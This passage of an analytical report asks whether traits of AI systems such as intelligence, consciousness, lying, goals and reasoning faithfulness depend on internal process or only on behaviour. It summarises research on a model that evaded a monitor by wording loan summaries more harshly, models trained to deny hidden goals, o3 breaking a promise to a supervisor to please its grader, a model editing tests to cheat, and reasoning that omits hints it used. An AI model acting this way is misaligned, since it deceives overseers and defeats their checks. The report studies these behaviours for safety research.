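3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

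Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

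Psychologism allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us although their minds work very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent.

To conclude that intelligence is syntactic, we also need an intelligent program in the same behaviour class as a table. Suppose an intelligent program stops after an hour and always gives the same reply to the same conversation so far. A table of its replies computes the same function. If the table is not intelligent, then intelligence is syntactic, because the same behaviour class contains both an intelligent program and one that is not. Fox's conjecture that intelligence is time-bounded would make it syntactic for a different reason.

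The argument depends on the judgement that the table is unintelligent. Block says the table's processing lacks "richness", but admits he cannot say much about what richness is. He thinks he doesn't need to, because a definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. But someone who thinks intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly can accept that the table is intelligent, and no test of its replies would prove them wrong.

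### Why nobody could build the table

Block estimates the size of the table from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1,500 conversations. A tree with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say is smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but it still needs about 10^750 replies. Even if the judge types only six sentences, the tree needs about 10^90 replies, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

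Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample can refute. The table's size doesn't matter in computability theory either, because the table is a finite program and belongs to its behaviour class whether or not anyone could build it.

Size does matter when we want to know what a real conversation reveals about a real machine. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that passing the test can rule out a table:

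1. Choose k test conversations at random. If the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them, the chance of such a result from a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10^27 for k = 1,000.
2. A table that handles half of all possible conversations needs a number of entries that grows exponentially with their length.
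3. By a very generous estimate, the universe can store at most 10^200 bits.
4. English carries about 5 bits of information per word, so there are more than 10^200 possible conversations of 140 words. No table could cover half of them, and 140 words take less than a minute to say.

The conclusion hardly depends on the estimate in step 3. If the universe could store 10^1,200 bits, the test would need about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time signals need to cross a large machine. With that limit, no table could last longer than about 27 seconds in the test. A table filling a sphere with a one-mile radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than 6 seconds.

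The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 5 bits per word, there are about 3.5 × 10^13 possible nine-word openings, so the model could not store even one bit for each. It must compute its replies in some more compact way, but we cannot infer which way from the arithmetic.

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. Block's lookup table is conceivable, so passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. If size is limited, behaviour becomes strong evidence about the process that produces it, but using behaviour this way means accepting that the process matters. Shieber also says he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument might still show the test to be insufficient.

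Ruling out the table leaves many other processes. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. For a longer conversation, the machine solves the same equations for longer, so it need not grow exponentially with the conversation's length. Block called such a machine arguably unintelligent, and extended the claim to simulations of a person's neurons or psychology. According to Shieber, Block later said this went too far.

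Aaronson considers a bolder argument from program size in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Some critics of Searle's Chinese room say that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but that a compact program with the same behaviour would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson observes that if they are right, the compact program would be conscious because it is compact. He is reluctant to take a position.

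Compactness seems more plausible as evidence of intelligence than as part of its definition. Adding 10^1,500 idle states to an intelligent program would make it as large as Block's table without changing how it produces its replies. If compactness were necessary for intelligence, adding those states would make the program unintelligent.

### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the symbols by their shapes and passes back fluent answers without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer following the same rules as a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

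Searle uses "syntax" to mean symbol manipulation, which covers everything a program does, including its output. His slogan that syntax is not enough for semantics is therefore not a claim about syntactic properties in this report's sense.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. The man in the room is one part of a larger system, much as a processor is one part of a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders say that his brain would then support two minds, and that he could not know from his own experience what the other one understands.

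The scale of the example also makes it harder to trust our intuitions about what such a system would understand. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations per token if it uses each weight once. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token.

Searle's conclusion is stronger than Block's. Block thinks some programs with the right behaviour are unintelligent but leaves open that others are intelligent, whereas Searle thinks no program is enough for understanding. Aaronson notes that if Searle's best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, Searle would say the friend had never been a person.

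If no program understands anything just by running, as the Chinese room argument concludes, then the set of programs that understand is empty. Understanding is then trivially a semantic property of programs, because no two programs with the same behaviour differ in whether they have it. Understanding would instead belong to the physical system that runs the program, and an examiner could not find it by reading code. If the systems reply is correct, the room might understand Chinese, but it remains open whether another program that gives the same replies could fail to. In either case, the Chinese room does not show that understanding is syntactic in the sense used in computability theory.

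### Unfolding a recurrent network

Some scientific theories tie consciousness to the pattern of causes and effects inside a system. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much its parts affect one another as a single whole. Under this theory, a system is conscious if Φ is greater than zero, which is always true of recurrent networks and never of feed-forward ones. In recurrent processing theory, feedback is also necessary and sufficient for consciousness. According to that theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual system is unconscious, and we see something consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

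*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a feed-forward network can imitate any recurrent one. The simplest method is to replace repetition in time with extra layers. If a recurrent network has 1,000 units and runs for 100 steps, we can build 100 layers of 1,000 units, each layer computing one step. The output is the same, but nothing feeds back. This method requires a fixed number of steps. More generally, feed-forward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like.

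We can also raise Φ without changing the output. Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent device with a high Φ into a feed-forward network, then add layers that undo its effect on the signal. This is like adding a number to a result and then subtracting it. Integrated information theory also derives what a system experiences from its causal structure. With the right device, a network could therefore report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was smelling ham. Other researchers have measured different amounts of integrated information in two networks that behave the same way.

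The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and measurements of consciousness are based on people's reports.
2. Every recurrent system has feed-forward equivalents with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the connection between the two is what we want to explain.

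Suppose a recurrent network reports its experiences as a person would, and a feed-forward network makes identical reports. If we accept that the feed-forward network is conscious, any theory on which consciousness requires feedback is false. If we deny it because the network lacks feedback, no report could count against such a theory, so the theory is untestable.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that science must describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it", but their premises do not support a conclusion that strong. Integrated information theory makes consciousness syntactic, at least if we treat a network's connections as physical ones, and Doerig and colleagues argue that reports cannot confirm this. That doesn't show that consciousness is semantic, because a trait can depend on internal structure even if nobody can test whether it does.

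### Evidence other than reports

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that the twins behave identically but say that only one is conscious. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science of such theories that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that evidence of experience need not come from reports. If an awake person with normal sight looks at a clear picture, we can infer without asking that they see it, because we know that we would. They consider reports good evidence only when the speaker has no reason to lie, the pathways from experience to speech are intact, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. An unfolded network fails the third condition, so its reports deserve less weight.

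They also propose an experiment in which researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent processing in their own brains and notice whether their experience changes. This would test whether feedback matters without assuming that it does. Doerig and colleagues had already answered that a magnetic pulse is just another input, so a feed-forward network could reproduce every response to it. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that if integrated information theory is true, what people report is disconnected from what they experience. We could then not trust the first-person reports on which the theory is based.

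The experiment could still provide evidence about which processes human consciousness depends on. But it would not show whether a feed-forward network that makes the same reports is conscious, because every subject would have a recurrent brain. Usher and colleagues accept a similar limit and recommend testing theories on humans rather than on systems very different from us, which leaves open whether most AI systems are conscious.

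### Whether the argument also rules out functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other mental states. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, a desire for relief and a cry. A behaviourist would mention only the injury and the cry. Functionalists therefore also consider internal organization as well as behaviour, but it does not matter to them whether neurons, silicon or something else provides it.

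Global workspace theory, a functionalist theory, holds that information becomes conscious when the system makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Doerig and colleagues say that their argument does not affect this theory, and they sketch a feed-forward version of the workspace. A series of layers copies the shared information forward, and any process can read it from any layer, so the unfolded network still has a workspace.

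Usher and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would rule out functionalism if we replaced the unfolded network with Block's table. A table can give the same replies as a system with a workspace, so we cannot tell them apart by their reports. In an earlier exchange, Herzog and colleagues had answered that the table also has a workspace if we define a workspace functionally. That is hard to accept, because the table contains no separate processes that could share information. If matching behaviour is enough for having a workspace, the theory becomes a form of behaviourism.

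Kleiner and Hoel generalized the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They compare what a theory predicts about a system's experience with what experimenters infer from its reports. If we can swap in a system that changes the prediction but not the reports, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. In *C-Wars* (2020), Ganesh argues that a broad class of functionalist theories avoids this problem.

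*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) applies the argument to algorithms by comparing any program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory makes different predictions about the two, it in effect treats consciousness as syntactic, and Hoel counts it as falsified. If it always makes the same prediction for both, the prediction depends only on the function, so the theory in effect treats consciousness as semantic. Hoel calls such a theory trivial because its predictions could never conflict with the behavioural evidence.

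Neither step is secure. The first assumes that systems with the same behaviour must be equally conscious, which anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the process would deny. The second is not secure because two things can both depend on a function without always agreeing. For example, the theory that anything able to multiply is conscious depends only on the function, but it is not trivial, because it predicts that a pocket calculator is conscious and nothing in the calculator's behaviour supports this.

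Hoel concludes that current language models are not conscious because they are too close to systems, such as lookup tables, which no testable and non-trivial theory could count as conscious. Even if he is right about the theories, his conclusion also assumes that such a theory could capture the truth about consciousness. He thinks that theories based on continual learning avoid the problem, since a fixed network cannot substitute for one that keeps changing. It is not obvious that they do, because Block's table, which has a reply for every possible conversation up to that point, could be extended to cover every possible life history. The extended table would reproduce a learner's behaviour over any finite lifetime.

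### Indicators of consciousness

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a more practical approach in 2023 and developed it in a second paper in 2025. They derived 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness, and ask how many of these a system has. One indicator is a workspace with limited capacity, so the system must select what to share. Another is a mechanism that monitors how reliable the system's own perceptions are. They do not rely on behaviour, because a language model trained on human writing can imitate what conscious people say. In 2023, they judged that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

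"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (Butlin et al., 2023) adopts the working assumption of computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The paper therefore leaves out integrated information theory. It includes recurrent processing theory but interprets recurrence as applying the same operation repeatedly, so an unfolded network whose layers all perform the same operation can still count as recurrent.

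"Has a limited-capacity workspace" is a syntactic property, since a lookup table could give the same outputs without one. Whether consciousness is also syntactic depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If global workspace theory is correct, the workspace is part of what consciousness is. Someone undecided between theories can treat a workspace only as evidence of consciousness.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, build that uncertainty into their method. They sort theories by the level of description that each treats as decisive:

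| Level | What decides whether a system is conscious |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | What it does |
| Computational | Which computations it performs |
| Causal-structural | How its physical parts affect one another |
| Organismic | Whether it is organized like a living organism |
| Organism–environment | How it interacts with its surroundings |

Chandaria and colleagues assign a probability to each level and combine these with evidence from indicators. Evidence about finer levels counts for more in their model, because an algorithm determines behaviour but different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the probabilities assigned to the levels and how the assessor interprets the evidence. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as estimates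 of how likely the models are to be conscious.

The level also determines what an examiner has to inspect. An examiner can, at least in principle, work out which computations a network performs from its weights and the code that runs them. To apply integrated information theory, the examiner would also need to inspect the hardware, because the theory's supporters calculate Φ from physical connections. The same network could run on an ordinary processor or on a chip with a separate circuit for each unit, and Φ could differ between the two even though the program and weights were identical.

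## Deception, goals and the use of forbidden information

Some regulators need to know whether a lender's software uses an applicant's race. Users may want to know whether a chatbot lies, what goal it pursues and whether it reports its reasoning truthfully. Whether these questions concern a system's internal process or only its behaviour depends on how we define each trait, and most of the traits can be defined either way.

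### A lender that guesses group membership

Suppose the law forbids a lender to take membership of some group into account. Its plain program approves every applicant whose income exceeds 50 (in thousands). Another program, which we can call the guessing program, also reads a bit z from the applicant's postcode, which is 1 in areas where members of the group live and 0 elsewhere. It does the following:

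1. Set g, a guess about group membership, equal to z.
2. Approve the applicant if income exceeds 50, unless g is 1 and z is 0.

Because g always equals z, the exception never applies, and the two programs give every applicant the same answer. But suppose an applicant has an income of 60 and a z of 0. If we pause the guessing program after step 1 and change g from 0 to 1, it refuses the loan, but we can't make this change in the plain program because it has no g.

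Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, give a definition under which the guessing program does use group membership. A program has "proxy use" of a protected attribute if some part of the program meets two conditions:

- The part's result is a perfect proxy for the attribute, meaning that for everyone in the population we can work out each from the other.
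- The result influences the output, meaning that for some values of the other inputs, changing this result alone changes the output.

If z matches group membership for every applicant, g meets both conditions. The plain program has no part that meets both, as long as an applicant's income doesn't reveal their group membership. The two programs compute the same function but only one has proxy use, so proxy use is a syntactic property.

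Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also score the strength of a proxy from 0 to 1 and measure its influence. To measure the influence of g, we pick an applicant at random, replace g with the value from another random applicant, and find the probability that the decision changes. Suppose half of all applicants earn more than 50, half have a z of 1, and the two are independent. The decision then changes only if the original applicant earns more than 50 and has a z of 0 while the other applicant has a z of 1. The probability of this is 1/8, so the guess has a substantial influence by this measure, although it has never affected a decision.

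The lender could reply that it treats nobody differently, since no applicant would get a different answer by moving house or leaving the group. A compiler might also delete the guess, because g can't be 1 when z is 0. That would turn the guessing program into the plain one, and it would be odd if compiling a program could make it lawful.

This reply seems right about the guessing program as it stands, but the guess could matter if someone changed the program. If the lender bought data on group membership and used that to set g instead of the postcode, the program would start refusing group members who live outside the group's usual areas. A regulator therefore has a reason to want the guess removed even if it is harmless today. Datta and colleagues' repair method removes it by replacing the offending part with a constant. Setting g to 0 gives the same decisions as the plain program, so the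 lender loses nothing by the repair.

In other cases the code is only evidence about behaviour. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), discusses a bank that hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want them. In a simple version, half the applicants from each group are keen on a loan. The bank makes offers to keen applicants from mostly white postcodes and to reluctant applicants from mostly black ones. Both groups then receive offers at a rate of 50%, so comparing the rates does not reveal the use of race. Reading the program would reveal it, but so would comparing only the keen applicants, since all those from mostly white postcodes get offers and none from mostly black postcodes do.

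For a given population, the gap in approval rates between two groups is a semantic property. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to audit classifiers and varied the information each network received. For estimating this kind of gap, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access to the classifier's hidden layers.

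### Four requirements that no function can meet

No definition based only on inputs and outputs could separate the lender's two programs. Datta and colleagues also prove a more general result. They list four properties that a definition of "use" should have:

- **Explicit use:** if the attribute is an input, and changing it alone can change the output, the program uses it.
- **Preprocessing:** a program that uses the attribute still does so if it calculates one of its inputs exactly from the others instead of reading it.
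- **Dummy inputs:** adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if the inputs carry no information about the attribute, the program does not use it.

They prove that no definition based only on the function can have all four. Let X and the protected attribute Z be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

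1. A program that reads Y and Z and returns 1 if they differ uses Z, by explicit use.
2. It still uses Z if we also give it X, which it ignores.
3. By preprocessing, it still uses Z if it calculates Y from X and Z instead of reading it.
4. This program always returns X, so Z never affects its output. We can therefore drop Z as a dummy input, and the program that reads X and returns X must use Z too.
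5. But X carries no information about Z, so by independence this program does not use Z, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct. Datta and colleagues' own definition avoids the contradiction at step 4 because it depends on the program's text. Z still appears in that text, so it does not count as a dummy input. They accept that two programs for the same function can therefore get different verdicts.

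Someone who wants a behavioural definition could instead give up one of the four properties. Explicit use is a candidate because the program in step 1 returns X for everyone in the population, so its answers carry no information about Z. The theorem also does not rule out behavioural rules that never mention "use". American law has rules of both kinds, according to Datta and colleagues. Disparate treatment is the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute, while a claim of disparate impact starts from different outcomes, whatever their cause.

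Checking for proxy use is practical only for fairly simple programs. In one test, Datta and colleagues hid a decision tree that predicts students' alcohol consumption inside a tree that predicts their grades, and their algorithm found the hidden tree every time. However, the algorithm can miss a proxy made of many parts that each have little influence. A deep neural network written in their programming language would also be far too large to search.

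### When a false statement is a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a language model that used forbidden information in a way that appeared deceptive. The model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or only picked up a habit of harsher wording.

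Smith and colleagues compare this with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. One behavioural test is to give the dog a new input, such as a clearly sceptical owner, and see whether it keeps whining. The test would fail only on something like Block's table, which has a separate reflex for every situation.

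Lying is easier to define than strategic deception because it doesn't require a plan. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines it as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Whether lying is semantic depends on what we mean by belief. If a belief is something the system represents internally, lying is syntactic, because a lookup table could give the same false answer without representing anything. Smith and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If behaviour means outputs, two systems that compute the same function have the same beliefs, and lying is semantic.

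Researchers mostly use behaviour to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model says it doesn't have this information when asked directly, but it chooses the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On new questions of this kind, models trained to assume that the user is male or female behaved accordingly in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

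Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation so far clearly establishes it.
- The model says it when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.
- The model predicts its training text well, and could not do so without the belief.

All three depend on the conversation or on the model's outputs, including the probability it gives each word. Two models with the same outputs on every input would get the same labels, so lying is semantic under this definition too.

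This helps to interpret one of their main results. Two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. One is lying and the other is honest, but nobody could tell which from a transcript of the denial alone. The lying model pursues the goal in other conversations, so the two models compute different functions, and the difference shows in their behaviour as a whole.

### How accurate lie detectors are

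Most internal lie detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's hidden activations. Cooney and colleagues tested two of them. One reads the activations during the model's reply, and the other reads them while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". A third detector uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when it is asked 50 unrelated questions after the reply, instead of its activations.

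The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly labels honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompts that encourage lying | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
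| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning as well as the reply scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues had removed responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also rechecked an earlier probe, whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. The probe caught 73.2% of lies after Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold.

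Hollinsworth and colleagues did better with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% or 3% of the honest ones, depending on the threshold. If lies were rare, most of the flagged denials could still be honest. For example, if one denial in 1,000 were a lie and the probe flagged 2% of honest denials, about 20 of the roughly 21 denials flagged per 1,000 would be honest.

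The results were less consistent across all eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained or borrowed. They measured how often the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two that hide the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

This may not have required hidden activations. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The baseline's median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so an examiner who saw only output probabilities would have done about as well on a typical model. Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, found that access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies in four language models,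 although further layers added little. The two findings may be compatible, because the baseline involves asking the model an extra question, while Goyal and colleagues' auditor is given only the original question and reply.

A probe's failures are hard to interpret. The Bird Labs model behaves normally towards free-tier customers but denies having the hidden goal if asked. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not believe it has the goal, in which case the denials would not be lies. That is plausible, but any missed lie could be excused in the same way unless there is separate evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out a similar circularity. We need examples of lies to test a lie detector, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection.

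### Optimisers and goals

Definitions of goals can also be internal or behavioural. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything.

Being an optimiser in this sense is a syntactic property. Suppose one program stores a map of 100 towns and searches for the shortest route between two of them when asked. Another stores the shortest route for each of the 9,900 possible pairs of start and destination. Both programs compute the same function, but only the first is an optimiser.

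Under a behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict its behaviour. Smith and colleagues note that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often predict the third. By this standard, both programs have the goal of finding short routes, and having a goal is a semantic trait.

If a road closes and someone deletes it from the stored map, the searching program finds a way around, while the table keeps sending people down the closed road. Someone who prefers the behavioural definition could reply that the map should count as an input. The two programs would then compute different functions, and a tester could tell them apart by changing the map. A table that covered every map would need an entry for each of the roughly 10^1,490 ways to connect 100 towns. Like Block's table, it would be too large to build, so good performance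 on new maps is strong evidence that a program uses a more compact method, such as search.

A trained network's goal can be unclear because training did not include inputs that distinguish between possible goals. In one well-known case, developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so both goals led to the same moves. They lead to different moves when the coin is elsewhere, so the difference between them is semantic even though training did not reveal it.

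### Separating reward-seeking from obedience

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

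They could have stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, but the model might not believe the prompt or might recognise it as a test. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that. Its output was what an obedient model would have produced. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed beliefs through training:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
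2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use each style.

A model that follows the grader will change its style when the grader's preference changes, even though users want the opposite. The two preferences must conflict because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would agree, and adopted that style.

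To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In both conditions, the documents describe OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

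| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. A separate experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The grader's preferences shifted this model's coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

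The evidence about o3 comes from one training run. The method also assumes that training on the documents changes only the intended beliefs, an assumption that Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly.

They define reward-seeking partly by what is inside the model, which has to represent the grader and act on its beliefs about the grader. They measure only behaviour, but they measure it in retrained copies of the model. Networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training, just as the two networks that drew the same skull responded differently to changes in their weights. The method therefore measures a syntactic trait of the original model.

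Someone who thinks behavioural tests are enough could reply that a retrained copy is a different system. If the original would never encounter an input that changed its beliefs about the grader, its reward-seeking would never affect anyone. If it might encounter such an input, for example by finding the grading script among its files, the difference is already in its behaviour and a good enough test could find it.

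### Whether written reasoning reports the computation

Suppose a program for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n prints "I added the numbers one at a time" and then the answer. The statement is true if the program uses a loop to add them, but false if it uses the formula n(n+1)/2. The program prints the same text in both cases, so whether its explanation is true is a syntactic trait.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes it in instructions to a model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness as a relation between how information flows through the hidden layers and how it gradually appears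 in the text.

The most common tests still look only at behaviour. A researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it. In one 2025 study it cites, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

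Models trained to reason at length may still be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training, but the test used only one kind of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions.

A hint test can show that an explanation is incomplete by revealing that the answer depends on something the reasoning leaves out. Passing the test does not show that the explanation is faithful, since the program that reports adding numbers one at a time could pass any number of such tests while using the formula.

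Researchers have also edited the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model probably did not need that text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2026 on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. It also cites findings from 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. In such cases the text is part of the computation, like the running total in the loop, because the model reads its earlier words to produce the next ones. Even then, the model might not use the words the way a human reader would understand them.

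Recent models also show gaps between reasoning and action. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in some transcripts they acted for the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's monitoring of hidden activations during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

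Someone interested only in behaviour could judge reasoning by whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to other questions, rather than by whether it is faithful. "I added the numbers one at a time" would pass as an explanation of the formula's answers, because it leads to the right prediction for every n. It would fail if the reader wanted to predict how long the program takes.

### The case for judging safety by behaviour alone

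A system can harm people only through its effects on the world. Suppose we count all those effects as output, including running time and anything an attacker could read from the hardware. If two systems have the same output for every input, replacing one with the other would never make anyone outside the system better or worse off, so it would be strange to call one safe and the other dangerous.

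This applies to hidden goals as well. People worry about a scheming model because they expect it to act against them at some point, perhaps when nobody is watching or nobody can stop it. Each of those situations is an input. If the model would behave well in all of them, its hidden goal would never hurt anyone. But a model with no bad goals is dangerous if it gives out the recipe for a nerve agent by mistake.

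Gumbau Mezquita builds this view into the mathematics. In part of his paper, a system is aligned if and only if its behaviour meets a condition on every input, so a single violation makes it misaligned. Each of the worries in this section, if it matters at all, would then make a difference to the system's behaviour on some inputs.

| Worry | Inputs that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A lender uses group membership | Pairs of applicants who differ only in membership or in a proxy for it |
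| A model lies about a hidden goal | Tasks in which it could pursue the goal |
| A model obeys only to please the grader | Situations in which it learns that the grader wants something else |
| Written reasoning leaves out a cause | The same question with that cause removed |

Black-box testing is still not enough. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and a capable model may behave well because it recognises a test. The internals can then provide evidence about how the model behaves on untested inputs. Cooney and colleagues take a similar view in what they call the weak hope for lie detectors. The aim is to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes, so a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, would still be useful.

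Their strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. They argue that a single dangerous action might be a one-off mistake, whereas evidence that the model also had a misaligned goal would suggest that it will try again. But someone who judges safety by behaviour alone can accept this argument, because it uses beliefs to predict future behaviour.

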